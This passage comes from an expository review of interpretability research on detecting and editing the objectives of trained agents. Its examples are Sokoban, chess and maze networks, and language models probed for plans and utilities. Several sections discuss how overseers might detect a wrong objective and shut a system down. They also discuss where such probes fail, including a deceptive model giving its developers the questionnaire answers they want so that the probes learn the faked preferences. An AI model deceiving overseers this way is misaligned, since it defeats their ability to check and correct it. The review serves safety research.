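Wentworth also argues that training favours compact solutions, and that one reusable search takes fewer parameters than many separate rules. This is more convincing for recurrent networks than for transformers. A recurrent network runs the same weights repeatedly, so it can reuse a search without extra parameters. A transformer producing a single output would need another copy of the search for each layer where it started one, so it would save far fewer parameters.

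Another commenter used the chess engine Stockfish to argue that the best optimisers can't be retargeted. Stockfish's search would work for any goal, but the heuristics that speed it up are only good for winning. Those heuristics and its table of solved endgames would be useless if the goal were to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has on the board. The commenter expected specialised heuristics to multiply a system's speed, so that general methods couldn't compete.

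One reply largely accepted this, but argued that such specialised systems would not be general AI, which poses most of the risk. The commenter answered that even a general AI will be much better at some tasks than others, just as humans are general but still build specialised tools for jobs they do badly.

The Stockfish example is a stronger objection to retargeting than to detection. An overseer who found Stockfish's evaluation of positions could learn that the engine was trying to win, even if no edit could make it equally good at collecting pawns. Someone in the same discussion suggested using this knowledge to retrain a model whose target turned out to be wrong. This would help only if an overseer could find the search, and a later forum post, *searching for searching for search*, concludes that looking for it has such serious conceptual problems that it may not be worth pursuing.

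### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Experiments on game-playing networks provide some evidence on this dispute. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a recurrent network that plays on an 8 by 8 grid with four boxes and four targets. The network runs its three layers three times before each move. Its training was model-free, meaning it was given no explicit model of how moves change the board.

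Bush and colleagues first guessed that a planner would need two concepts: the direction from which the agent will next step onto a given square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Either could also take the value "never". They trained linear probes to predict these values from the 32 activations at each square in a layer. The probes did far better than similar probes trained on the board itself, and their predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets.

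To test whether the agent used these routes, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long path for a box. They added the probe's "never" vector to the activations along the short path, and a direction vector at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, this made the agent solve the level by the long path in 90.1% to 98.8% of the agent levels and 56.2% to 80.6% of the box levels. Vectors from random probes succeeded at most 33.7% of the time on average.

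Extra thinking time improved the plans. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, the routes they decoded predicted its later actions more and more accurately. Among copies of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training, those whose plans were easier to decode tended to solve more additional levels when given time to think.

A successful intervention still ended with every box on a target, so the edits changed how the agent pursued its objective but not the objective itself. This is good evidence that the agent represents a plan that guides its actions. The evidence that it evaluates its plans is weaker, since it consists of examples in which the agent seems to drop a blocked or inferior route for a better one. Bush and colleagues did not isolate any part of the network that scores plans. They needed little circuit-level work, but they had to guess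 the right concepts and know that the network's activations correspond to the squares of the board.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a similar network by inspecting each of the 96 channels of its hidden state, the activations it carries from one step to the next. They found that 59 of the channels hold the plan. For example, a high value at a square in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen plan channels lowered it by 41.3%.

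The weights between these channels show how the network builds a plan:

- Some weights start short path segments at the boxes and at the targets.
- Others extend each segment, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. They favour straight lines over turns.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a segment and erase it, so that an alternative can take over.
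- Where two short-term plans send a box in different directions from the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The researchers used this understanding to improve the agent. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved a 40 by 40 level after they multiplied the extending weights by 1.4.

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the values in these channels to a function that scores each possible action in a given situation. They also claim to have found a mesa-optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained system that is itself an optimiser. The channel values come closer to an evaluation than anything in Bush and colleagues' results. But the same activations serve as both the plan and its score, so an overseer can't separate out the score to check which outcomes score highly.

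The scores also leave out part of the agent's criterion. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, but the channels don't encode route length. The agent generally takes the shorter route because that one connects first. Suppose one route is 6 squares long and another is 10, and each grows by one square per round from both ends. The shorter route connects after 3 rounds and the longer after 5, by which time the shorter one is already suppressing the longer one. An overseer who read only the scores would conclude that the agent was indifferent to distance. The clearest sign of what the agent is trying to reach is in the weights that start path segments at the target squares.

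This account depends on circuit-level work throughout, and 21 of the channels still have no clear meaning. But the work produced better tools than probing. Edits to the channels for box movements changed the agent's next action as intended 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits based on probes. For agent movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues say this is because the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

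### Look-ahead in a chess network

A year before the Sokoban results, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found signs that a network looks ahead to its own future moves (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024). They studied the network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, without the engine's external search. This network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a weaker version doesn't, each with one best sequence of moves. The player makes the 1st and 3rd moves in that sequence, and the opponent makes the 2nd.

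The researchers used activation patching, in which they replaced some activations with those from a slightly altered board and measured how the output changed. Patching the 3rd move's landing square in layer 10 made the correct 1st move much less likely, with an average effect that would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching most other squares had far less effect. One component in layer 12 often passes information from the 3rd move's square back to the 1st move's. A probe predicted the 3rd move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

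This shows that the network represents a future move and uses it. It doesn't show that the network computes an evaluation, and Jenner and colleagues state that they did not test whether it compares different lines of play. They combined the two directions of research by asking whether the network as a whole looks ahead, then tracing information through individual components to find the answer.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the result to the 5th and 7th moves, though the 7th seems to be near the network's limit. It also reports that the network considers more than one line, since disrupting the squares that matter to one line often makes the network choose the other. That is closer to search, but it doesn't show which part of the network ranks the lines. The component in layer 12 also matters a lot for some patterns of moves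 and much less for others, so a detector that learned where to look from one kind of position might look in the wrong place in another.

The network can also find the right move by looking ahead and then play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would play if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer has the right answer and the final output doesn't. The look-ahead works much as usual in these puzzles, but the later layers increasingly favour cautious play. For instance, the network passes over a winning sacrifice and makes a quiet move. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the right move was still ranked first until the last processing step. When the researchers pushed the activations away from caution, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

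This network has a separate output that estimates who will win, so its evaluation is easy to read. In 97.0% of these puzzles, that output rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network prefers. The evaluation therefore doesn't determine which move the network chooses, just as the CoinRun agent walked past the point its critic scored highest. An overseer who had located the look-ahead and read the evaluation would expect a checkmate, but the network would play a quiet move. The action-selection mechanism has to include the late preference for caution, even though Sandmann and colleagues can't yet say exactly how the network implements it.

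### Forward planning in language models

The evidence from language models is less complete. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active after a first line ending in "grab it", before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The model had represented possible endings in advance and written the line to reach one of them. The experiment doesn't isolate what made the model choose "rabbit" over "habit".

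The result came from detailed circuit tracing. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that such explanations hold only for the prompt studied, whereas an analysis of the weights covers every input. Arghal and colleagues took a more top-down approach, using probes to decode plans from their grid-world agent.

Many current language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Sandmann and colleagues cite work that describes such a model as guiding a search through possible chains of reasoning. The limit on steps in a single pass matters less for these models, because they can read what they have already written. Some candidate plans may therefore appear in plain text, but whatever leads the model to drop one plan for another may still be in its activations.

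Sandmann and colleagues also mention earlier work on language models whose prompts contained false examples. The correct answer was readable halfway through the network, but later layers replaced it. A plan decoded from the middle of the network may likewise never affect the output, so an overseer has to check that changing the plan changes what the model does.

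## Reading the target out of activations with probes

Colognese and Jose could not locate the part of the maze network that selects actions, so they probed most of the network's layers for information about the target.

To train a probe that finds the cheese, a researcher runs the network on many mazes and records one layer's activations and the cheese's location for each. The researcher fits the probe on some of the mazes and tests it on the others. The network's weights stay fixed. Both kinds of probe in *High-level interpretability* are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results.

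A full-image probe takes in a whole layer, or some of its channels, and predicts a coordinate such as the cheese's horizontal position. In the layer with 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers, each maze gives the probe one example with 32,768 inputs. Its score is the coefficient of determination,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the true position in maze $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the probe's guess and $\bar{y}$ is the average position. Suppose the cheese is at positions 2, 5 and 8 in three test mazes. Guesses of 3, 5 and 7 give $R^2 = 1 - 2/18 = 0.89$. Guessing 5 every time gives 0, and guesses of 8, 5 and 2 give $1 - 72/18 = -3$.

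A convolutional probe takes the activations at one position in the layer's grid at a time and predicts whether the cheese is there. The same layer therefore gives 256 examples per maze, each with 128 inputs. The score is the probe's average accuracy. If only one position contains the cheese and every position counts equally, a probe that always predicts "no cheese" is right 99.6% of the time. Colognese and Jose give 0.5 as the baseline score, which implies that the positions with cheese have the same total weight as the positions without it.

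Convolutional probes can work only on layers that preserve the maze's spatial layout. Later layers may hold features like "go left", which show up in a channel's total activation rather than at one position. Colognese and Jose suggest that full-image probes might suit these features better. But a full-image probe can have far more inputs than there are training mazes, so it can fit those mazes perfectly by chance, and only its score on new mazes is evidence that the layer encodes the target.

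### What a probe score measures

Colognese and Jose at first treated probe scores as a stand-in for mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about where the cheese is. A commenter pointed out that this was wrong, and they added a correction to their post. The reason is a theorem called the data processing inequality:

$$I(t(X);Y) \leq I(X;Y)$$

Here $X$ is the picture of the maze, $Y$ is the cheese's location, $I$ is mutual information and $t$ is any computation on the picture. The picture shows exactly where the cheese is, so no layer of the network can hold more information about the location than the picture does, and a researcher looking for the most mutual information could stop at the input.

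The same problem had come up in research on language. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that, given a mild assumption, the internal representations of BERT, a language model, contain as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does, and suggests that probing them for such properties may not be well grounded. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) accepts this theorem but calls it unintuitive in practice, since BERT's representations are much more useful than raw text to a model that has to learn from them. It measures the information available to a learner with limited data, and by that measure processing the text can add information.

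Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition that fits probes more directly. They give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. These have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, but the information is useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. Their definition therefore starts with a family $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. The observer's remaining uncertainty about $Y$ after seeing $X$ is

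$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

where $f[x](y)$ is the probability that rule $f$ gives to the true answer $y$ after seeing $x$, and the infimum selects the best rule in the family. The usable information is the improvement over the best guess that ignores $X$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

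If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller family, the two can differ greatly. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be in the left or right half of the maze, so the observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. The best linear rule for the raw picture always gives the correct half a probability of 0.6, and the best linear rule for a middle layer always gives it 0.9. The usable information is $1 - 0.74 = 0.26$ bits in the picture and $1 - 0.15 = 0.85$ bits in the middle layer, although the picture has the full 1 bit of mutual information with the cheese's half. The earlier layers have put this information into a form that a linear rule can use more easily.

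Xu and colleagues also show that usable information equals $R^2$ multiplied by the variance of the quantity being predicted, if the rules are linear and each outputs a bell curve of fixed width around its guess. The score of a full-image probe therefore estimates usable information on a different scale. Usable information is never negative, because the observer can always ignore $X$. A negative score on new mazes means that the probe has learned coincidental patterns in its training mazes.

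Usable information is arguably the better quantity to measure when looking for objectives. Each layer of a network starts by computing weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so a location that a linear probe can find is also easy for the next layer to use. Training may therefore favor putting the cheese's location in this form if later layers need it. But finding the location with a linear probe is only indirect evidence that later layers use it, because a layer can make information easier to read as a side effect.

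The result also depends on the choice of probe. A representation that encodes something in a highly nonlinear form can contain a lot of information about it but little usable information, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes. The paper also describes a conditional version of usable information, which counts only what a representation adds beyond some other variable. In the maze, this measure could subtract what a linear rule can already get from the picture.

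### Cheese, gem and mouse

Colognese and Jose compared the "cheese" mouse, the "top-right" mouse and a network with the same architecture but random weights. They typically used 1,500 pictures of mazes and trained separate probes on most of the convolutional layers.

Their first experiment probed all three networks for the location of the cheese. Only the cheese mouse needs this location to choose its moves, so they predicted that its later layers would score highest. It did score higher than both other networks in the middle and later layers.

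The random network still scored above 0.5, although it had learned nothing. Colognese and Jose think this is because convolutional layers keep the rough layout of the picture, and shortcut connections carry earlier activations past some layers. The scores jump where these shortcuts rejoin the network. Without the random network for comparison, readers could easily mistake information carried over from the input for something the trained network had learned.

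In the second experiment, they put both cheese and a red gem in random places and probed the cheese mouse for the locations of the cheese, the gem and the mouse itself. As they expected, the cheese and mouse locations were easy to decode in the middle and later layers, and the gem's location was hard to decode. The probe for the gem scored about as well on the cheese mouse as on the random network.

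The gem was harder to detect than the cheese even in the raw picture, so its low scores in later layers might partly reflect how it looks. Colognese and Jose reply that the mouse was even harder to detect in the picture, yet probes on later layers found it easily. But the mouse always starts in the bottom-left corner, so a probe might locate it from the outline of the maze alone.

The cheese mouse also trained in mazes where cheese was the only object. Its layers may carry little information about gems because it never needed to recognise them during training, not because it recognises gems but ignores them when making decisions. A harder test would check whether the probes could still identify the target of a network that had to recognise both objects, for example because gems sometimes blocked the way. Colognese and Jose describe the experiments as an initial exploration rather than a rigorous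 analysis.

### From probe scores to a decision

*High-level interpretability* then turns these measurements into a simple detection method. An overseer who wants to know whether a mouse is going for the cheese or the gem would do the following:

1. List the possible targets, here the cheese and the gem.
2. Put the mouse in a maze, let it take one action, record the picture and the activations, and reset. Repeat this 1,500 times.
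3. Label every picture with the locations of the cheese, the gem and the mouse.
4. Train probes to predict each location from the activations of each layer, and score them on mazes kept aside for testing.
5. Compare the scores in the middle and later layers, where action selection probably happens.
6. If the gem scores higher than the cheese, conclude that the mouse has the wrong objective and shut it down. Otherwise, let it run.

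The cheese scored higher for the cheese mouse, so the method correctly predicted that the mouse would go to the cheese. It also worked to some extent when a yellow star replaced the gem.

This method misses any target that isn't on the overseer's list. Colognese and Jose imagine applying it to a future AI trained to promote human flourishing, using activations recorded during training. They expect that choosing what to probe for would be very difficult, because there would be so many candidates and the AI's concepts might not match human ones.

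The method also failed on a known target, the top-right corner of the maze. Probes could decode the corner's location in every network, including the one with random weights. That location depends only on the size and placement of the maze, and any network that preserves the picture's layout is likely to preserve this information too. The probes therefore could not identify the objective of the top-right mouse, the network whose misgeneralised goal had made the maze interesting. The scores also cannot distinguish a mouse that seeks the cheese from one that avoids it.

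Comparing raw scores between objects is also risky, because some objects are easier to see than others. It would be safer to compare how much each object's score exceeds its score in a random network, but the overseer would still be relying on a rough guess about where action selection happens.

They suggest a less ambitious use for cases where an overseer can find an objective but can't interpret it. If the AI has been pursuing something good and the information in its objective suddenly changes, the overseer could treat the change as a warning, shut the system down and investigate by other means. The overseer wouldn't need a list of targets, but would need to have found the right activations and to know that the AI's earlier behaviour was safe.

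### A language model in a grid

Arghal and colleagues applied this kind of probing to a language model, GPT-OSS-20B. They gave the model a grid as text, with one symbol for each square, and asked it for one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like.

Before looking inside the model, the researchers checked that it behaved as if it had a goal. Its moves became less accurate on larger and more crowded grids, as expected of an agent that was trying but sometimes failing. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. As described earlier, it sometimes strayed toward a useless key.

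Arghal and colleagues trained probes to predict what was in a given square from its coordinates and the model's activations. Each square had one of five labels: agent, goal, wall, open space, or padding outside a small grid. The activations came from the last three positions of the prompt, just before the model began its written reasoning, and from the equivalent positions after it had finished. Applying the probes to every square produces a map.

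A nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 1,024 hidden units, labelled about 70% of the squares correctly. On 11 by 11 grids, it labelled 75.7% correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes its surroundings nonlinearly.

The design of the linear probe may explain part of this gap. Its score for label $c$ in the square $(x, y)$ has the form

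$$s_c(x,y) = w_c \cdot h + a_c x + b_c y + k_c$$

where $h$ stands for the activations and the other letters are numbers that training fixes. The activations raise or lower a label's score by the same amount in every square. To mark (5,7) as the goal in one grid and (1,4) in the next, a probe needs to combine the activations with the coordinates in some other way, such as by multiplying them. This probe would therefore struggle to draw a map even if the activations stored the goal's coordinates in a simple linear form.

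Another of their experiments, in which they trained probes to predict the number of steps to the goal, avoids this problem. The linear probe did about as well as the nonlinear one. Before the model reasoned, the linear probe was off by 3.40 steps on average and the nonlinear one by 3.16, with $R^2$ values of 0.42 and 0.40. Training a linear probe to predict the goal's coordinates directly, as full-image probes do in the maze, would be a fairer test of how the model encodes location.

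The decoded maps are blurry. The nonlinear probe found 83% to 99% of goal squares, depending on grid size, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. Its single best guess was on average less than 2 steps from the true goal, even on the largest grids. It did worse at finding walls. The map was clearest in the middle layer of the three tested, and decoding accuracy fell from 75% to 60% once the model had finished reasoning.

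### Whether the model acts on the decoded map

Arghal and colleagues next worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map, ranging from 88.4% on fairly open grids to 37.4% on the most maze-like ones.

This is suggestive, but luck could explain much of it. On an open grid, two of the four moves usually bring an agent closer to its goal, so about half of all moves would look optimal even on a map with the goal in a random place. Also, an average of 86.9% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid, a higher share than on the decoded map. If the decoded map accurately recorded what the model believed, we would expect the model's moves to fit that map better than the real grid.

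Arghal and colleagues attribute this to having reduced a blurry map to a single best guess. When they allowed up to 10 likely positions for the agent and the goal, the maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did. But allowing more positions makes it easier for any move to count as optimal, so part of this improvement would appear even if the map were unrelated to the model's choices.

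They also tried to decode the model's plan. A small decoder took the same activations and predicted the next 10 moves all at once, so it couldn't use its earlier predictions to work out later ones. Their best decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time with activations from before the reasoning and 66.5% with activations from after it. Activations from before the reasoning did better for the first five moves together, with all five correct in 7.3% of predictions, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

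Arghal and colleagues infer that the model has a rough long-range plan before it reasons, and that reasoning shifts its activations towards the next move. Larger decoders did not do consistently better than smaller ones, which is some evidence that the decoders were extracting the moves from the activations rather than solving the grid themselves.

Random guessing is a weak comparison, though, because paths often continue in a straight line. Suppose the model repeats its previous move 60% of the time. A decoder that could read only the first move and predicted it five times in a row would get all five moves right in $0.415 \times 0.6^4 = 5.4\%$ of cases, not far below 7.3%. The improvement after reasoning is even less surprising, because by then the model has usually written down which move it will make next.

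The most direct test of whether the model uses this information is to replace it. On 7 by 7 grids, Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The single-layer replacements mentioned earlier never changed the model's move in 456 runs. Replacing every layer at once did change it, but only at the grid symbols or just before the model output its move. In 144 control runs where both grids called for the same move, the replacement left the move unchanged.

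Replacing every layer's activations at the grid's symbols changed the model's move, which is unsurprising because it is almost the same as showing the model a different grid. Replacing the activations at the end of the prompt, where the probes had found the map, did not change the move. The model can still look back at the grid, so the map might be a summary that it makes but doesn't rely on. Arghal and colleagues suggest instead that the information is spread over many layers, and they leave what causes the model's moves for later work.

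### A goal stated in the prompt

The prompt marked the goal square with a G, included a legend defining G as "Goal", and contained instructions to reach it in as few steps as possible. The probe therefore only had to detect the G to label a square as the goal.

The cheese mouse was trained on pictures and rewards, with no instructions about what to pursue, so any tendency to pursue cheese came from training. Finding the cheese's location in its activations is therefore some evidence about what it had learned to pursue, although weak evidence for the reasons given above. By contrast, any language model that reads its instructions carefully might encode the location of the G, even if it had no intention of going there. A deceptive model, for example, would need to know what its users wanted in order to appear helpful.

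To help separate these cases, researchers could run a control in which they show the model the same grids but ask it to count the walls, then probe for the location of the G. If the probe worked as well as it does when the model is trying to reach the G, it would be detecting a conspicuous symbol rather than an objective. If it worked much worse, its score would at least depend on the task.

The clearest sign of a goal acquired in training was the model's attraction to useless keys, but the probes weren't trained to detect it, because none of their labels was "key". Adding that label would not be enough, since the prompt also shows where the key is and a probe might only pick up that information. A researcher would need to compare the model's activations before it moved in runs where it went for the key and similar runs where it didn't. The prompt doesn't supply a label for any acquired goal,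 so an overseer would have to guess what to look for or get the labels from the model's behaviour.

### Probing for preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, got their labels by asking 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers, because a model's choice can depend on which option comes first.

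They then fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers. This assumes that each outcome $o$ has a utility that varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean $\mu_o$ and variance $\sigma_o^2$. To predict the choice between $x$ and $y$, the researchers divide the gap between the two means by the combined spread:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

The probability of choosing $x$ is then the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If $x$ has mean 1.2 and variance 0.30, and $y$ has mean 0.4 and variance 0.34, then $z = 0.8/0.8 = 1$ and the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time. The fitting procedure concentrates on pairs whose utilities seem close and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons.

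If a model answered haphazardly, no set of utilities would predict its choices well. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved as models got larger. The largest models preferred $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$ in fewer than 1% of the sets of three outcomes that the researchers checked. Larger models also gave each gamble a utility closer to the average utility of its possible results, weighted by probability, which is one of the relations Hänni had proposed for identifying utilities. Some of the preferences were ones no developer would have chosen. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life.

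To test whether activations encode these utilities, the researchers had each model read one outcome at a time and trained linear probes on the activations to predict the mean and variance of its utility. They then used the resulting utilities to predict the model's choices. The probes did better in deeper layers and in larger models. In the largest models, they were nearly as accurate as the original fit, which could assign each outcome any utility that fit the data. A linear function of the activations can therefore predict most of what the questionnaire reveals.

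This doesn't show that the activations represent the model's own preferences, because a probe that detected how good an outcome sounds to people in general would also predict many of the model's answers. Most people would rather have less poverty than an asteroid strike, and a language model has read a great deal about what people consider good. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have increasingly similar utilities, and they suspect that this comes from similar training data. Their finding is also consistent with a probe that detects widely shared opinion. A better test would focus on outcomes where the model's choices differ from the ones it predicts other people would make.

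### Do the preferences hold up outside the questionnaire?

A model's answers may not be stable enough to count as preferences, and combining results from both orders of the options hides one kind of instability. A model that always answered "A" would choose each outcome half of the time and so appear indifferent between them.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) applies a stricter test of consistency. It examines whether a single stable utility, measured in dollars, can reproduce the numerical judgements that language models give, and concludes that it can't. These judgements are about the preferences of a person described to the model, not the model's own. The result is a reason to be careful about inferring exact exchange rates, such as the one between American and Japanese lives, from a model's answers, but it doesn't show that the rankings in *Utility Engineering*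 are unstable.

The rankings predict choices within the questionnaire well. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven newer models, using outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit.

They mainly wanted to know whether these preferences affect anything else the models do. They asked each model to write an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won. One version of the prompt named an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other named one it had ranked low. A panel of three other language models compared the two pieces of work without knowing which prompt had produced each.

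The work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties, which is no better than chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. The models could do better, since work done after a direct appeal to make a strong effort won 76.8% of comparisons. Some consequences also affected their work. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work done with no outcome named in the prompt.

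This is strong evidence that the rankings don't work as incentives for these models, but weaker evidence that they aren't real preferences. A conscientious translator might work equally hard for any client while still caring which charity receives the fee, and developers train language models to do good work whoever benefits. The preferences might matter more when a model chooses between outcomes than when it decides how hard to try. Zhou and Ackerman cite other work from 2026 which found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

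Mazeika and colleagues also found some evidence of this kind. They asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But these questions are still about what the model would choose, and it doesn't have to carry out the choice.

Utility probes partly solve two problems with location probes. Their output distinguishes outcomes the model prefers, which get high values, from outcomes it would rather avoid, which get low ones. An overseer can also apply them to any outcome that someone can describe, without having guessed the target when training the probe. But the questionnaire, rather than the activations, determines which outcomes count as preferred. If a deceptive model gave the answers its developers wanted, the probe would learn to predict those answers. The ranking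 that the probe measures may also have little to do with how the model selects actions, just as the critic's scores in CoinRun had little to do with where the agent went.

To connect the two, researchers could train a utility probe on a model's questionnaire answers and apply it while the model works as an agent. In the grid with the useless key, they could check whether the probe assigns a higher value to picking up the key in runs where the model detours to get it. If it did, the questionnaire would have helped find a preference that the prompt never mentioned and that affected the model's behavior.

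## Changing a candidate objective to test it

A probe can show that a network's activations contain the location of the cheese, but not that the network uses it. Arghal and colleagues decoded a map of the grid from GPT-OSS-20B, yet replacing the activations that held the map left the model's moves unchanged. To find out whether a structure affects what an agent pursues, a researcher has to change it and see what the agent does. If the edit is the only difference between two runs in the same maze, it must have caused any difference in the agent's behaviour.

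An edit can change behaviour without changing the objective, though. For example, damaging a mouse's ability to see walls will also change where it ends up. A good test has to distinguish a new objective from a new belief or a lost skill.

### Four steps of a good test

Suppose a researcher thinks they have found the part of Colognese's maze planner that makes it value the star and ignore the gem. They could test this as follows:

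1. Edit the candidate and nothing else, for example by exchanging the weights for the star and the gem.
2. Before running the agent, predict the new target outcome. Here the mouse should go to the gem, wherever the gem is.
3. Check that the agent reaches the new target about as efficiently as it reached the old one. A damaged mouse might wander onto the gem by chance.
4. Decode the agent's beliefs and check that they haven't changed. If a probe now finds the star on the gem's square, the edit has misinformed the mouse and its objective may be the same as before.

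The fourth step is easy to get wrong. An edit halfway through a network can't affect the layers before it, so probes on those layers will always show unchanged beliefs. Later layers may hold unusual activations that a probe trained on normal runs misreads. Decoding several facts at once helps. If the probes still locate the walls and the mouse correctly but put the star somewhere new, they are probably working, and the edit has probably changed a belief.

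The researcher also needs a comparison edit of similar size, because a large enough change to almost any activations will alter what an agent does.

### Steering the maze mouse

Mini and colleagues did much of this test in 2023 on their maze network, which sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. They examined the 128 channels about halfway through the network and found 11 that track the cheese. In channel 55, for example, positive numbers appear where the cheese is and move when it moves.

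To check that the network uses these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with activations from a different maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork between cheese and corner in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. We shouldn't expect the first figure to be 100%, since a new cheese location often calls for the same move. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry some other information.

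The result was less clear when measured over every square of 30 mazes. Replacing the 11 channels changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves by 1.26% on average when the cheese's location differed and by 0.88% when it was the same. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. The cheese's location therefore affects the 11 original channels but not the randomly chosen ones, and it accounts for only part of the original channels' effect on the mouse's moves.

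The researchers then edited channel 55 by hand. They set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to 5.5, a value they had tuned on a single maze, and the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they used a normalised path probability:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps on the shortest path to the target square, and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the mouse makes the right move at step $i$. If a path has three steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, their product is 0.216 and the score is its cube root, 0.6.

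In 13 by 13 mazes without cheese, the average score over all target squares was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. The score is the geometric average of the probability of each correct move, not a success rate. On a ten-step path, a score of 0.647 means that the mouse has a 1.3% chance of making every move correctly, and 0.695 means 2.6%, although it may still arrive after a pause or a wrong turn. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

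The edits worked less well for squares further from the path between the mouse's starting point and the top-right corner. When the researchers copied in activations from mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse usually still went to the top right. But the unedited mouse also rarely visits distant squares, and the edits made it more likely to reach the target square at every distance.

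### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Mini and colleagues also steered the mouse without choosing individual channels. They recorded the layer's activations with the mouse at its starting square, once with cheese in the maze and once without. The difference is the "cheese vector", which they added to the activations $h$ at every later step, multiplied by a number $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(h_{\text{cheese}} - h_{\text{no cheese}})$$

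With $\alpha = -1$, this must hide the cheese while the mouse is at its starting square, because $h'$ is then exactly $h_{\text{no cheese}}$. It isn't guaranteed to work elsewhere in the maze, where $h$ is different. But across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork, while adding it had no such effect. For comparison, Mini and colleagues added random numbers of similar size, which made the mouse's moves somewhat incoherent.

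Alex Turner, who supervised the project, tried the cheese vector on the other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with different cheese regions. The vector worked on every network that ever took a detour to reach cheese, though less cleanly on some.

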